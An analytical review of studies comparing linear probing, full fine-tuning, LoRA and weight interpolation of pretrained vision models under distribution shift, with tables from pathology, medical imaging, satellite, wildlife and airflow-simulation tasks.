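Camelyon17, one of the tasks in *WILDS*, tests whether a model works at a new hospital. The input is a 96-by-96-pixel patch from a slide of lymph-node tissue, and the model predicts whether the central square contains tumour. The standard training set has 302,436 patches, but *Accuracy on the Line* notes that they come from only 30 slides at three hospitals. The OOD test set has 85,054 patches from ten slides at another hospital. Half of the patches contain tumour, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

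The shift between hospitals is large for a network without pretraining. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), such a network scored 96.6% on new patches from the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at two hospitals left out of training.

*MoVL* (Tian, Yue and colleagues, 2024) compared linear probing with full fine-tuning on this task using four backbones. The table gives percent accuracy at the unseen hospital.

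| Backbone | Pretraining | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Lead of full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 87.7 | 81.0 | −6.7 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 89.4 | 79.4 | −9.9 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 90.3 | 86.9 | −3.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP | 89.7 | 93.3 | +3.6 |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning by 4.1 points on average. A method that also trains a border of pixels around each image, while keeping the backbone frozen, averaged slightly higher, at 90.3%. Tian and colleagues attribute full fine-tuning's poor average to feature distortion. But with the largest backbone, full fine-tuning reached 93.3%, the highest accuracy of any model in the study.

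A high learning rate may be a simpler explanation for the ResNet results. Tian and colleagues fully fine-tuned the ResNets at a rate of 0.01, compared with 0.0001 for the CLIP models. Matsoukas and colleagues also settled on 0.0001 for pretrained ResNet-50s when they searched for the best rate on medical images. A rate 100 times higher could destroy much of what the ResNets learned in pretraining. The damage may have been hard to notice, because full fine-tuning still beat linear probing in 11 of 12 comparisons on the three datasets that the study treats as ID.

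Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Task-specific Fine-tuning via Variational Information Bottleneck*, reached the opposite conclusion about slides from several centres. They classified whole slides, each with only one label. A slide can yield over 10,000 patches, too many to train a backbone on at once, so they used the frozen backbone to select fewer than 1,000 informative patches per slide. They retrained the backbone and the classifier on those, then trained a new classifier on the updated features of all patches.

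The models were trained on an earlier dataset, Camelyon-16, and tested on 30 slides from each of the five Camelyon-17 centres. With the simplest classifier, which relies on the highest-scoring patch features, retraining raised F1 from 0.578 to 0.687. With three other, more complex classifiers, it raised F1 by between 0.03 and 0.11. The average gain was about 0.08, the same as on Camelyon-16 test slides, so the benefit of retraining carried over almost in full to the new slides.

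Both studies used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so the backbone can't be the reason retraining hurt in one and helped in the other. The studies differed in both tuning method and test protocol.

| | Patch study | Whole-slide study |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | One per patch | One per slide |
| Learning rate for the ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Retrained layers | All | Deeper layers only |
| Test slides | One hospital absent from training | Five centres, 30 slides each |
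| Effect of retraining | Accuracy falls from 89.4% to 79.4% | F1 rises from 0.578 to 0.687 |

The thousandfold difference in learning rate is the most likely cause. Li, Zhu and colleagues also restrained fine-tuning by freezing the shallow layers and keeping the network's normalization statistics fixed. Limiting changes to the early layers had also helped when Kumar, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned with SGD.

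The slide test was probably easier too. The Camelyon-16 slides came from two of the five centres in Camelyon-17, so only part of the test set came from unfamiliar hospitals. The gains were also smaller on AUROC than on F1, at 0.01 to 0.05. Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on the threshold that separates tumour from normal tissue. Retraining may have improved that threshold more than it improved the ranking of the slides.

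Stain colour is a further complication, because laboratories stain tissue differently and, in the Camelyon17 training set, the colour happens to correlate with the presence of tumour. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) randomly varied the stain colours during training. This raised accuracy at the unseen hospital from 75.3% to 90.5%, a larger difference than any between linear probing and full fine-tuning in the patch study.

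Gao and colleagues also prove, for a linear model, why hundreds of thousands of patches don't solve the problem. If there are fewer training hospitals than ways in which hospitals differ, some of those differences will correlate with the label by chance, and more patches from the same three hospitals cannot remove that correlation. Randomizing the colours can remove it, provided that this preserves the useful differences between hospitals, such as differences in the tissue that reflect how advanced their patients' cancers are.

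Developers often compute frozen features once, from unaltered images. Li, Zhu and colleagues present the ability to alter images during training as an advantage of their approach, so some of their gain may come from more varied images rather than from changes to the features. A fair comparison would give both methods the same colour variation.

The backbones in both Camelyon studies had no specialised pathology pretraining. Li, Zhu and colleagues tested such pretraining on another task, distinguishing subtypes of breast cancer, with no distribution shift. With frozen features, the AUROC was 0.879 after ImageNet pretraining and 0.904 after MoCo pretraining on pathology images. Retraining the backbone raised these figures to 0.935 and 0.948. Retraining therefore helped more than in-domain pretraining, even when the backbone had already been pretrained on pathology images.

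### Pathology models that encode the hospital

A model pretrained on pathology slides can still be sensitive to the hospital or scanner that produced them. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) compares the features of the same specimens scanned on different devices. For four of five foundation models, the features visibly grouped by scanner instead of by specimen, and numerical measures showed that the fifth was sensitive too. Freezing such a backbone preserves this bias along with its useful features.

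In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) retrained ten pathology encoders to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. They measured robustness with an index that is high when images close together in feature space share their biology rather than their hospital. The average index across three datasets rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The changes were often much larger on the Camelyon images.

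| Encoder | Robustness index on Camelyon, original | Robustness index on Camelyon, retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 0.702 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.382 | 0.872 |
| UNI2-h | 0.544 | 0.901 |
| Virchow2 | 0.799 | 0.935 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.862 | 0.926 |

Before retraining, the main groups in Phikon-v2's features matched the hospitals and were unrelated to whether the tissue contained tumour. After retraining, they matched tumour status and were almost unrelated to the hospital. None of the five hospitals had supplied images for the retraining, so the encoder had learned to ignore differences between hospitals more generally.

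Unlike the fine-tuning on Camelyon17, this retraining aimed at general robustness rather than one diagnostic task, and Filiot and colleagues tested the retrained encoders mostly as frozen feature extractors. On one benchmark of ordinary classification tasks, average linear-probing accuracy was 83.2% before retraining and 83.3% after. Retraining made the features less dependent on the hospital but no more informative for a linear head. Average scores on slide-level tasks rose more, from 54.9 to 56.6. The researchers work for the company that released the retrained models. Also, the robustness index does not measure diagnostic accuracy at a new hospital.

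Smaller changes can also reduce the bias. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a small trainable update learned from matched images of the same tissue. The update made encoders more consistent and improved performance on most downstream tasks. In the 2025 scanner study, adding a learned projection to the features reduced their variation between scanners and improved predictions of mutations in EGFR, a gene important in lung cancer treatment. Scanner bias is therefore a reason to correct the features, but it may not require retraining the whole backbone on the diagnostic labels.

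Training on diagnostic labels can also help across tumour types. Ammeling and colleagues trained models to recognise dividing cells, which help to show how aggressive a tumour is. They trained each model on one tumour type and tested it on the others. LoRA outperformed linear probing, and with the newest foundation models it did almost as well on unfamiliar tumour types as on familiar ones. It also performed nearly as well with 10% of the training data as with all of it. Dividing cells differ from similar-looking cells in fine details, which a linear head may not be able to extract from frozen features.

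Fully fine-tuned networks with more traditional architectures remained competitive in that study, so a large medical backbone with a linear head doesn't necessarily outperform an ordinary network trained end to end. Because the fully fine-tuned networks used different backbones, the comparison doesn't show whether LoRA or full fine-tuning is better for a given foundation model.

The classifier on top of the features matters too, as it did for satellite images. *Attention-based multiple instance learning for predominant growth pattern prediction in lung adenocarcinoma* (2026) compares frozen and fine-tuned encoders on lung cancer slides, using one dataset for fine-tuning and another for testing. When a majority vote over patches decided each slide's label, fine-tuning an ImageNet transformer raised its score from 0.338 to 0.651. With a classifier that learns which patches to attend to, fine-tuning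 raised the score only from 0.594 to 0.684, and the fine-tuned score varied by ±0.132. The better classifier therefore provided most of the improvement that had seemed to require fine-tuning.

### MedSAM from skin to breast images

MedSAM is a foundation model for outlining structures in medical images. A user draws a box around a structure, an encoder turns the image into features, and a decoder combines the features with the box to produce an outline. It had already been trained on over a million medical images when Haralovic, Akkaraju and colleagues adapted it to skin lesions in August 2026 (*When Adaptation Hurts*).

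The study compared six ways of adapting the model. Each version was trained on a set of 2,594 skin images and tested on held-out images from that set, skin images from another source, breast ultrasound images, and mammograms. In visual prompt tuning, the encoder stays frozen but receives extra trainable vectors, while the decoder is trained as usual.

The table shows the change in Dice score relative to zero-shot MedSAM. The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines on a scale from 0 to 1.

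| Method | Same skin dataset | Other skin dataset | Ultrasound and mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +0.007 | +0.008 | −0.018 |
| LoRA, encoder only | −0.001 | −0.005 | −0.043 |
| Decoder training, encoder frozen | −0.003 | −0.005 | −0.052 |
| Deep visual prompt tuning | −0.001 | −0.002 | −0.154 |
| Shallow visual prompt tuning | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.172 |
| LoRA, encoder and decoder | +0.021 | +0.026 | −0.176 |

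After training on skin images, full fine-tuning lost the least performance on breast images (ultrasound and mammograms), even though it could change the most weights. Standard LoRA gained the most on skin images but lost the most on breast images. No adapted model beat the original on breast images.

Among methods that use the same labels, preserving the features did hurt. Training the decoder on frozen features, the closest equivalent of linear probing, lost 0.034 more than full fine-tuning. But the test partly measures forgetting, because the target changed from skin lesions to breast tumours along with the type of image. It shows more about how much of MedSAM's general ability survived the training on skin images than about how well knowledge of skin lesions transferred to new conditions.

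The comparison also favours full fine-tuning in one respect. Haralovic and colleagues gave it a learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of the rate for the other methods, and used batches of one image instead of four. The smaller batches gave full fine-tuning four times as many steps, which would offset only part of the difference in rate.

The pattern of losses also points to the learning rate. At the higher rate, methods that adapted only the encoder or only the decoder lost about 0.05, while the three that trained the decoder and changed how the encoder processed images lost at least 0.15. Full fine-tuning also changed both parts, but at the lower rate, and lost only 0.018. Running standard LoRA at the lower rate would help show whether the method or the learning rate caused its large loss.

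Haralovic and colleagues then examined whether the models that changed least internally also performed best. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same images in feature space. On the breast images, similarity to the original model had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the change in Dice score in the decoder layers, but only 0.09 in the encoder layers. Similarity to the original model therefore predicted robustness only in the decoder.

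This finding is weaker evidence about causes than it appears. The 3,000 measurements share images and models, so Haralovic and colleagues advise against treating the significance values as strict tests. The decoder is also next to the output, so similarity in the decoder may partly reflect similarity in the output. Because the original model outperformed every adapted one on the breast images, a model whose output stayed close to the original's would naturally score better. The comparison of the two LoRA versions is more direct evidence that adapting the decoder can do harm, because both used the same learning rate.

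For every method, training with boxes randomly enlarged by up to 100 pixels gave the best results on skin images but worse results than exact boxes on breast ultrasound and mammograms. Standard LoRA's loss on the breast images, for instance, grew from 0.142 to 0.228. Choosing the training recipe by its results on skin images would therefore have led a developer to the wrong one for breast images.

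### Features designed to ignore the scanner

Freezing looks much better when pretraining has made the features stable under the changes that will occur later. Anatomix, a backbone for three-dimensional scans, was trained entirely on synthetic images to give the same anatomy similar features whatever the scanner or type of scan. In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) compared MaskGen, a method that uses anatomix's frozen features, with fine-tuning anatomix itself.

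MaskGen feeds both the original scan and the frozen features into a new U-Net. Trained normally, the U-Net would rely mainly on the scan, which predicts the training labels well but varies between scanners. MaskGen therefore hides randomly chosen input channels during training, so the U-Net also has to learn from the frozen features, which are more stable across scanners.

The table gives Dice scores in percent on six shifts. The U-Net in the third column had no pretraining and saw only the scans.

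| Task | Shift | U-Net on scans | Anatomix, full fine-tuning | MaskGen, anatomix frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs | CT to MRI | 57.4 | 56.8 | 67.5 |
| Brain tumours | Other MRI settings | 38.9 | 37.7 | 46.2 |
| Brain arteries | CT to MRI | 24.6 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| Heart | Mild to severe disease | 63.6 | 64.6 | 65.8 |
| Abdomen | Other MRI phase | 25.3 | 23.7 | 46.0 |
| Prostate | Other hospitals | 83.0 | 84.2 | 84.7 |

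MaskGen beat full fine-tuning on all six, although the differences for the heart and the prostate were within the margin of error. The gains were largest where the type of scan changed most, and anatomix had learned to ignore such changes. Fully fine-tuned anatomix did no better on average than the U-Net without pretraining. Fine-tuning on one type of scan did nothing to preserve features that also worked on another, so anatomix apparently lost the stability that made it useful.

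Several other differences keep this from being a clean test of freezing. MaskGen trains a U-Net of 36.9 million parameters on top of the frozen features, while anatomix has only 5.9 million. MaskGen also takes the original scan as input. When Diaz and colleagues trained a U-Net on the frozen features alone, its validation scores were below those of the best MaskGen setting on every dataset, by up to 6 points. Freezing the first half of anatomix and retraining the second gave an average of 48.3, compared with 47.4 for full fine-tuning and 59.7 for MaskGen.

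Diaz and colleagues also prove, under their assumptions, that using stable features alone limits performance whenever the scan holds additional information about the label. It worked best in this case to keep the stable features and have another network learn the additional information.

In-domain pretraining had very different outcomes for Anatomix and the pathology encoders. Anatomix already responds little to a change of scanner, so fine-tuning can only weaken that invariance. Many pathology encoders respond strongly to the scanner, a bias that further training could remove. Both kinds of backbone have a small domain distance, so a developer can't tell from that distance alone which case applies.

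### Ultrasound models with few labels

The advantage of full fine-tuning can also depend on how many labels are available to train the final classifier. In *Ultrasound Vision-Language Alignment via Contrastive Learning*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a CLIP-style model from CLIP's text encoder and an image encoder pretrained on about 4.5 million ultrasound images. They trained it on about 16,000 captioned ultrasound images, then tested its features on unseen breast and liver datasets.

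They trained either just the small layers that connect the two encoders, or these layers plus one or both encoders. They then tested the resulting features by fitting a new classifier to them with 1%, 10% or all of the available labels. The figures are AUROC.

| Trained encoders | Breast, 1% | Breast, 10% | Breast, all | Liver, 1% | Liver, 10% | Liver, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.629 | 0.732 | 0.902 | 0.744 | 0.824 | 0.862 |
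| Text | 0.675 | 0.773 | 0.907 | 0.758 | 0.834 | 0.868 |
| Image | 0.592 | 0.717 | 0.774 | 0.821 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| Both (full fine-tuning) | 0.533 | 0.643 | 0.764 | 0.560 | 0.659 | 0.869 |

With 1% of the labels (at most eight images), full fine-tuning was barely better than guessing on both liver and breast images. With all the liver labels, it had the highest score, but only by 0.001. Its features evidently still contained the information needed to classify liver images, but in a form that a classifier couldn't learn to use from a few examples. On breast images, it did worst no matter how many of the labels were used.

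Retraining only the image encoder gave the best results on livers when labels were scarce, but it reduced breast AUROC from 0.902 to 0.774 when all labels were used. The original CLIP, with no ultrasound training, reached 0.943 on breast images and 0.799 on livers. Lyu and colleagues suggest that ultrasound training helps most where the existing features are weak, which fits the results for both organs.

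Full fine-tuning also gave poor zero-shot results. The model classified 18.8% of the breast images correctly, compared with 61.5% when both encoders stayed frozen and 70.9% when only the text encoder was trained. On the liver images, full fine-tuning reached 27.2% and the frozen encoders reached 49.5%.

These results don't settle how well full fine-tuning could do on ultrasound. Lyu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for every variant, whether it trained 5 million parameters or 165 million, and they acknowledge that one rate may not suit them all. Their rate is ten times the one at which full fine-tuning lost least in the MedSAM study.

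## Does a weak zero-shot model mean that its features are not worth keeping?

A model with low zero-shot accuracy can still have features worth keeping, because zero-shot accuracy also depends on the head, which can be wrong even when the features are good. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is low on satellite and wildlife images, yet keeping the fine-tuned model close to CLIP has usually improved OOD performance on both. The exceptions come mostly from methods that copy CLIP's predictions or give its weights too large a share when averaging them with the fine-tuned weights.

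### Why a weak model might be a bad anchor

Weight interpolation and penalties on drift both pull the fine-tuned model toward the pretrained one. If the pretrained model misclassifies three satellite images in four, each step toward it should bring back some of its mistakes.

This argument is strongest for penalties on output scores. Suppose the training loss includes λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, between the pretrained model's class probabilities p and the fine-tuned model's probabilities q. For a single training image, the loss is lowest at

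q = (y + λp) / (1 + λ)

where y is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The penalty thus has the same effect as mixing the pretrained model's guesses into the labels. If λ is 1 and the pretrained model gives 90% to one wrong class and nothing to the right one, the ideal fine-tuned model gives 50% to the right class and 45% to the wrong one. The right class still wins on this training image, but on an OOD image a similar pull could tip the prediction.

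A penalty on changing the features doesn't depend on the captions or the head. If the pretrained features already separate the classes, the network can keep them and learn a new head without incurring any penalty. Whether the features are worth keeping therefore depends on why the zero-shot model is weak. If only the head is wrong, copying the model's outputs does harm but keeping its features doesn't. If the features lack something the task needs, both can do harm. Weight interpolation is a mixed case because it averages the caption-based head along with the backbone.

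### A wrong head on useful features

Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task, gives the clearest example of a weak zero-shot result caused by the head rather than the features. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 on it without training. Both scored 50.01%, about what a model would get by giving the same answer for every patch. In the patch study by Tian and colleagues, linear probes on the same two backbones reached about 90% at the unseen hospital. The frozen features held most of the information the task needed, but the caption-based head made almost no use of it. Full fine-tuning of the larger model still did better, so useful features aren't necessarily best left frozen.

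Rewording the prompt can change a zero-shot score considerably, even though the model's weights stay the same. Jeon and colleagues put differently worded questions to several vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. InstructBLIP scored between 50.0% and 68.0% on Camelyon17 and between 9.7% and 18.2% on FMoW. Phi-3.5-vision scored between 4.1% and 9.9% on iWildCam, a wildlife task.

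*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often such models fail to use information that they have encoded. The paper uses small trained probes to find evidence of an object and its colour, material or shape in a model's internal layers. It estimates that the model had encoded the necessary visual evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. The lower bounds, which allow for imperfect probes, are 77.5% and 61.0%.

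*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for six models. On 83 examples where altering the image had little effect on one model's output, linear probes on each model's image encoder could tell altered from unaltered images with 72% to 79% accuracy. That was 66 to 71 percentage points above the share of examples in which the model's answer changed. On examples where the answers did respond to the alterations, probe accuracy was 86% to 91%. But detecting that an image has changed is easier than answering a question about it, so this experiment is weaker evidence about task-relevant features than the Camelyon17 experiment.

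Sometimes the problem is even closer to the output. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) points out that biases toward particular outputs can hide answers that a probe recovers from a language model's internal layers. If recalibrating the outputs closes the gap, the low score was not evidence of a deeper failure. None of these three studies shows that an image encoder has good features for satellite or medical images, where the features may never have captured the necessary information.

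### Interpolating toward a model that fails the task

iWildCam is another of the *WILDS* tasks. A model must identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras, choosing among 182 categories, and the OOD images come from cameras absent from the training data. Wortsman and colleagues measured performance on it by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all categories so that rare animals count as much as common ones. On the OOD part of FMoW they measured accuracy in the region where each model did worst.

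They fully fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14 on each task and then averaged its weights with those of the zero-shot model. The last column gives the best score at any value of α. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Zero-shot | Full fine-tuning | Interpolation, α = 0.5 | Interpolation, best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, ID accuracy | 28.0 | 73.3 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| FMoW, OOD accuracy in worst region | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 49.7 |
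| iWildCam, ID macro F1 | 15.1 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| iWildCam, OOD macro F1 | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 | 46.4 |

Interpolating equally between the zero-shot and fine-tuned models beat full fine-tuning out of distribution by 3.5 points on FMoW and 6.2 on iWildCam, although the zero-shot model was poor on both. In distribution, the interpolated model scored 0.3 points lower than full fine-tuning on FMoW and 3.7 points higher on iWildCam.

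On the OOD part of iWildCam, the averaged model scored 46.1, far above the 27.7 midpoint of the two original models' scores. Wortsman and colleagues also found that on ImageNet and its shifted versions, accuracy at every α was at least as high as a straight line between the two endpoints would predict. These results undercut the simple argument against a weak anchor, which assumes that an average of two models performs somewhere between them.

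This is easiest to explain when fine-tuning changes only a linear head. Averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' output scores. A wrong zero-shot prediction overrides a correct fine-tuned one only if the zero-shot model favours its wrong class by a larger margin, so a weak model that is also unsure does little damage. On most of the distribution shifts tested, the zero-shot model was more confident than the fine-tuned one and overrode it more often than the reverse. The opposite was true on ordinary ImageNet images.

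Zero-shot CLIP gets 23.8% right in FMoW's worst region, whereas random guessing among the 62 categories would get less than 2%, so CLIP's features and captions already fit the task to some extent. Camelyon17 would be a harsher test, because zero-shot CLIP does no better than chance there.

Interpolation brings the features back toward the pretrained ones. Morelli and colleagues measured a CKA similarity of only 0.40 between CLIP's image features before and after full fine-tuning on ImageNet. Interpolation raised the similarity to the original features to 0.83. But the improvement in accuracy need not come from the recovered features alone, because averaging weights can help in other ways. On ImageNet, Wortsman and colleagues also averaged the weights from successive steps of fine-tuning, with no extra share for the pretrained model, and this improved accuracy both ID and under shift. They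 didn't report that comparison for FMoW or iWildCam. The interpolation results on those two datasets show that averaging with a weak zero-shot model can help, but they don't quite show that its features are good.

### Does the best mixture move toward the fine-tuned model?

Wortsman and colleagues don't report which α was best on FMoW and iWildCam. On both datasets, OOD performance at α = 0.5 was within 0.3 points of the best result, so a developer would have gained almost nothing by finding the best α.

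Their more detailed ImageNet results show what the best α depends on. The table gives percent accuracy for the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16, sorted by full fine-tuning's lead over the zero-shot model.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Full fine-tuning | Lead of full fine-tuning | Best α | Accuracy at best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 49.8 | 36.7 | −13.1 | 0.25–0.30 | 54.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 65.6 | −12.0 | 0.20–0.30 | 80.1 |
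| ObjectNet | 53.0 | 49.6 | −3.4 | 0.40 | 57.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.2 | 46.3 | −1.9 | 0.40 | 54.1 |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9 | 70.9 | +9.0 | 0.70 | 73.2 |
| ImageNet (ID) | 68.3 | 81.3 | +13.0 | 0.65–0.75 | 82.6 |

The best α tracks how much fine-tuning improves on the zero-shot model's accuracy, not how high that accuracy is. Zero-shot accuracy is lowest on ImageNet-Sketch, but full fine-tuning does slightly worse there, so the best mixture favors the pretrained weights. On ImageNetV2, the best mixture favors the fine-tuned weights because fine-tuning adds 9 points, even though the zero-shot model is much more accurate there than on ImageNet-Sketch.

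By this pattern, α should be high on FMoW and iWildCam, where fine-tuning adds more than 20 points. Morelli and colleagues' results with CLIP ViT-B/16 fit this, with a best α of 0.9 on FMoW and 0.8 on iWildCam. The OOD gains over full fine-tuning were limited. The larger ViT-L/14 evidently worked with a larger share of the zero-shot weights, perhaps because its pretrained features were better.

No one has a reliable rule for the best mixture. Abdollahpoorrostam (2024), who examines sharpness, or how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly, writes in *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* that we have a limited understanding of when interpolation improves OOD error. Sharpness measured over the whole CLIP model was not a reliable guide to OOD accuracy, but sharpness measured layer by layer correlated with the OOD accuracy of interpolated models.

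### Cases where staying close lost

In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with CLIP ViT-B/16 and found that the methods they compared did better on iWildCam without interpolation at α = 0.5. The same interpolation helped on DomainNet, where zero-shot CLIP is strong.

This conflicts less with the earlier success on iWildCam than it seems to. The earlier result used the larger CLIP model, and for ViT-B/16 a value of 0.5 is well below the 0.8 that worked best for Morelli and colleagues. Some of the methods in the newer comparison also already restrain the weights, so interpolation has less to correct. In *StarFT* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), for example, interpolation raised average accuracy on the shifted ImageNet test sets from 58.8% to 62.5% for ordinary full fine-tuning,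 but only from 64.4% to 64.5% for the paper's own restrained method.

The explanation that Aminbeidokhti and colleagues offer concerns Mixout, a method that repeatedly switches a random share of the weights back to their pretrained values during training. They treat the result as an average of M models, whose expected OOD error is approximately

bias² + variance/M + covariance · (M − 1)/M

plus a term that grows with the distance between the models' weights. Averaging many models reduces the variance term, but the bias stays. A fixed pretrained anchor adds to the bias when the task requires the weights to move a long way, as on iWildCam. The formula assumes that all the averaged models come from the same training procedure, so it doesn't strictly apply to interpolation with a zero-shot model.

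Their remedy replaces the fixed anchor with a moving average of the weights, which starts at the pretrained model and follows the network as it learns the task. Even when the zero-shot model is poor, this still restrains each stretch of training, but it doesn't tie the network to the pretrained model throughout. They found that several versions of LoRA designed for robustness were competitive on DomainNet but less effective on iWildCam, and suggest that a low-rank update may not be flexible enough for a task so far from pretraining.

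Kim and colleagues found larger losses when they compared methods for fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/16 on both *WILDS* tasks. FLYP trains the image and text encoders with CLIP's own pretraining objective. CAR-FT penalizes the fine-tuned model for matching images to general context captions differently from the original model. CaRot trains the network to match the output scores of a teacher model, which starts as a copy of the zero-shot model and slowly moves toward the fine-tuned one. StarFT penalizes changes in how images match captions that contain an irrelevant detail, such as a bird "in the desert".

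| Method | iWildCam, OOD | FMoW, OOD | iWildCam, ID | FMoW, ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 11.0 | 18.7 | 8.7 | 20.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 35.6 | 40.2 | 47.2 | 68.6 |
| FLYP | 36.6 | 40.1 | 48.5 | 68.6 |
| CAR-FT | 37.0 | 40.7 | 45.8 | 68.4 |
| CaRot | 29.2 | 26.8 | 40.6 | 51.9 |
| StarFT | 37.1 | 41.0 | 50.1 | 68.4 |

CaRot scored 6.4 points below ordinary full fine-tuning on the OOD part of iWildCam and 13.4 points below it on the OOD part of FMoW, although it beat full fine-tuning on every ImageNet test set. Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to the weak zero-shot model that the teacher starts from. The teacher may also have updated too slowly, which would have kept it wrong for much of the training, since they took its update settings from CaRot's original paper. CaRot did equally badly ID, so a developer would notice the problem before deployment.

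The same study also had a smaller failure that would be much harder to notice. The first version of StarFT compared the new and old scores for all captions, including those of the image's true class. On iWildCam it reached 49.8 ID, better than FLYP, which has the same training objective without the penalty, but only 35.0 OOD, 1.6 points worse than FLYP. Kim and colleagues then left the true class out of the comparison, so the penalty no longer opposed increases in its score, and the OOD result rose to 37.1. They give no margin of error for these figures. The pattern is still what we would expect from the formula for output penalties, because the original model's scores for the true class are the ones most likely to be wrong when zero-shot accuracy is low.

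Some penalties tied to a zero-shot model's outputs can help even when the model is weak. CAR-FT and the final StarFT both beat full fine-tuning OOD on the two tasks, though only by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Yuan and colleagues report that their penalty on predictions consistently improved results on FMoW with four versions of CLIP. Morelli and colleagues' simple feature penalty, which doesn't constrain the head, did as well on FMoW as their best method.

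### Vision-language models after LoRA

Jeon and colleagues also trained three of their vision-language models with LoRA on the *WILDS* tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training.

| Model | iWildCam, before | iWildCam, after | Camelyon17, before | Camelyon17, after | FMoW, before | FMoW, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.6 | 91.1 | 51.1 | 95.3 | 16.3 | 72.7 |
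| Phi-3.5-vision | 9.9 | 91.2 | 66.7 | 93.4 | 10.9 | 77.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 1.9 | 12.1 | 68.0 | 99.9 | 18.2 | 41.2 |

Accuracy rises steeply with training in most cases. LLaVA-1.5 went from under 5% to over 91% on iWildCam, so its zero-shot score did not indicate how accurate it would be after training. InstructBLIP reached only 12% on the same task. Its LoRA update had a rank of 8, compared with 128 for LLaVA-1.5 and 64 for Phi-3.5-vision. A rank of 8 may have been too small for iWildCam's 182 categories, although it was enough for the two classes of Camelyon17.

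These results are probably from ID images. Jeon and colleagues don't state the split for this experiment, but the scores are very high for an OOD test. Phi-3.5-vision's 77.0% on FMoW is 25 points above the best ordinary classifier in the same study and close to the 73.3% that Wortsman and colleagues obtained on ID images with fully fine-tuned CLIP.

LoRA keeps the old weights, but here it changed the image encoder's features. The experiment did not include a linear probe or full fine-tuning of the same models. It shows that a model that performs near chance can be an excellent starting point, but it does not show how much of the original features the trained model still used.

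### A weak airflow model without captions

In all these examples, a text-derived head or answer format could explain the low zero-shot score. In *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) studied a model that uses no text. Their network predicts the airflow around a wing section, from which they compute the lift. They pretrained it on 254,909 simulations of conventional wing sections and adapted it to sections that keep the airflow smooth over much of the surface. For a second target task, they also changed the simulation's physics to model where the smooth flow turns turbulent.

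Without further training, the model's average lift error was 0.88 times the mean lift on the first task and 0.94 times on the second. Predicting zero lift every time would give an error of 1.00. The model's error on unseen conventional sections was about a nineteenth of its error on the first task, so it had not simply memorized its training shapes.

They then compared several ways of adapting it with 1,000 simulations, which covered either a few wing shapes under many flow conditions or many shapes under about one condition each. One method froze every pretrained weight and added small trainable convolutional layers alongside, increasing the parameter count by 5%. Another retrained only the output layer and the normalization layers, which rescale signals throughout the network. The figures are lift errors, so lower is better.

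| Method | New shapes, few in training | New shapes, many in training | New shapes and physics, few in training | New shapes and physics, many in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 0.0537 | 0.0453 | 0.0605 | 0.0528 |
| Normalization and head only | 0.0566 | 0.0478 | 0.0602 | 0.0602 |
| Frozen backbone with adapter | 0.0412 | 0.0353 | 0.0487 | 0.0464 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0387 | 0.0329 | 0.0478 | 0.0421 |

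The frozen backbone with an adapter recovered 83% of full fine-tuning's improvement over training from scratch in the first column, and 81%, 93% and 60% in the others. The pretrained weights therefore provided most of the benefit of pretraining without being updated, even though the model's zero-shot predictions were almost worthless.

The adapter alone could not have produced this result. When Pochinapeddi and colleagues attached the same adapter to a frozen backbone with random weights, the error in the first setting was 0.1117, more than twice that of training from scratch.

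Retraining only the head and normalization layers, which hold 0.05% of the weights, cut the zero-shot error in the first setting from 0.4951 to 0.0566. Doing the same with a random backbone left the error at 0.5526. But retraining these layers of the pretrained model was no better than training from scratch, and in three of the four settings it was worse. The pretrained features were useful, but a new output layer was not enough to exploit them. They needed further processing inside the network, which the adapter provided.

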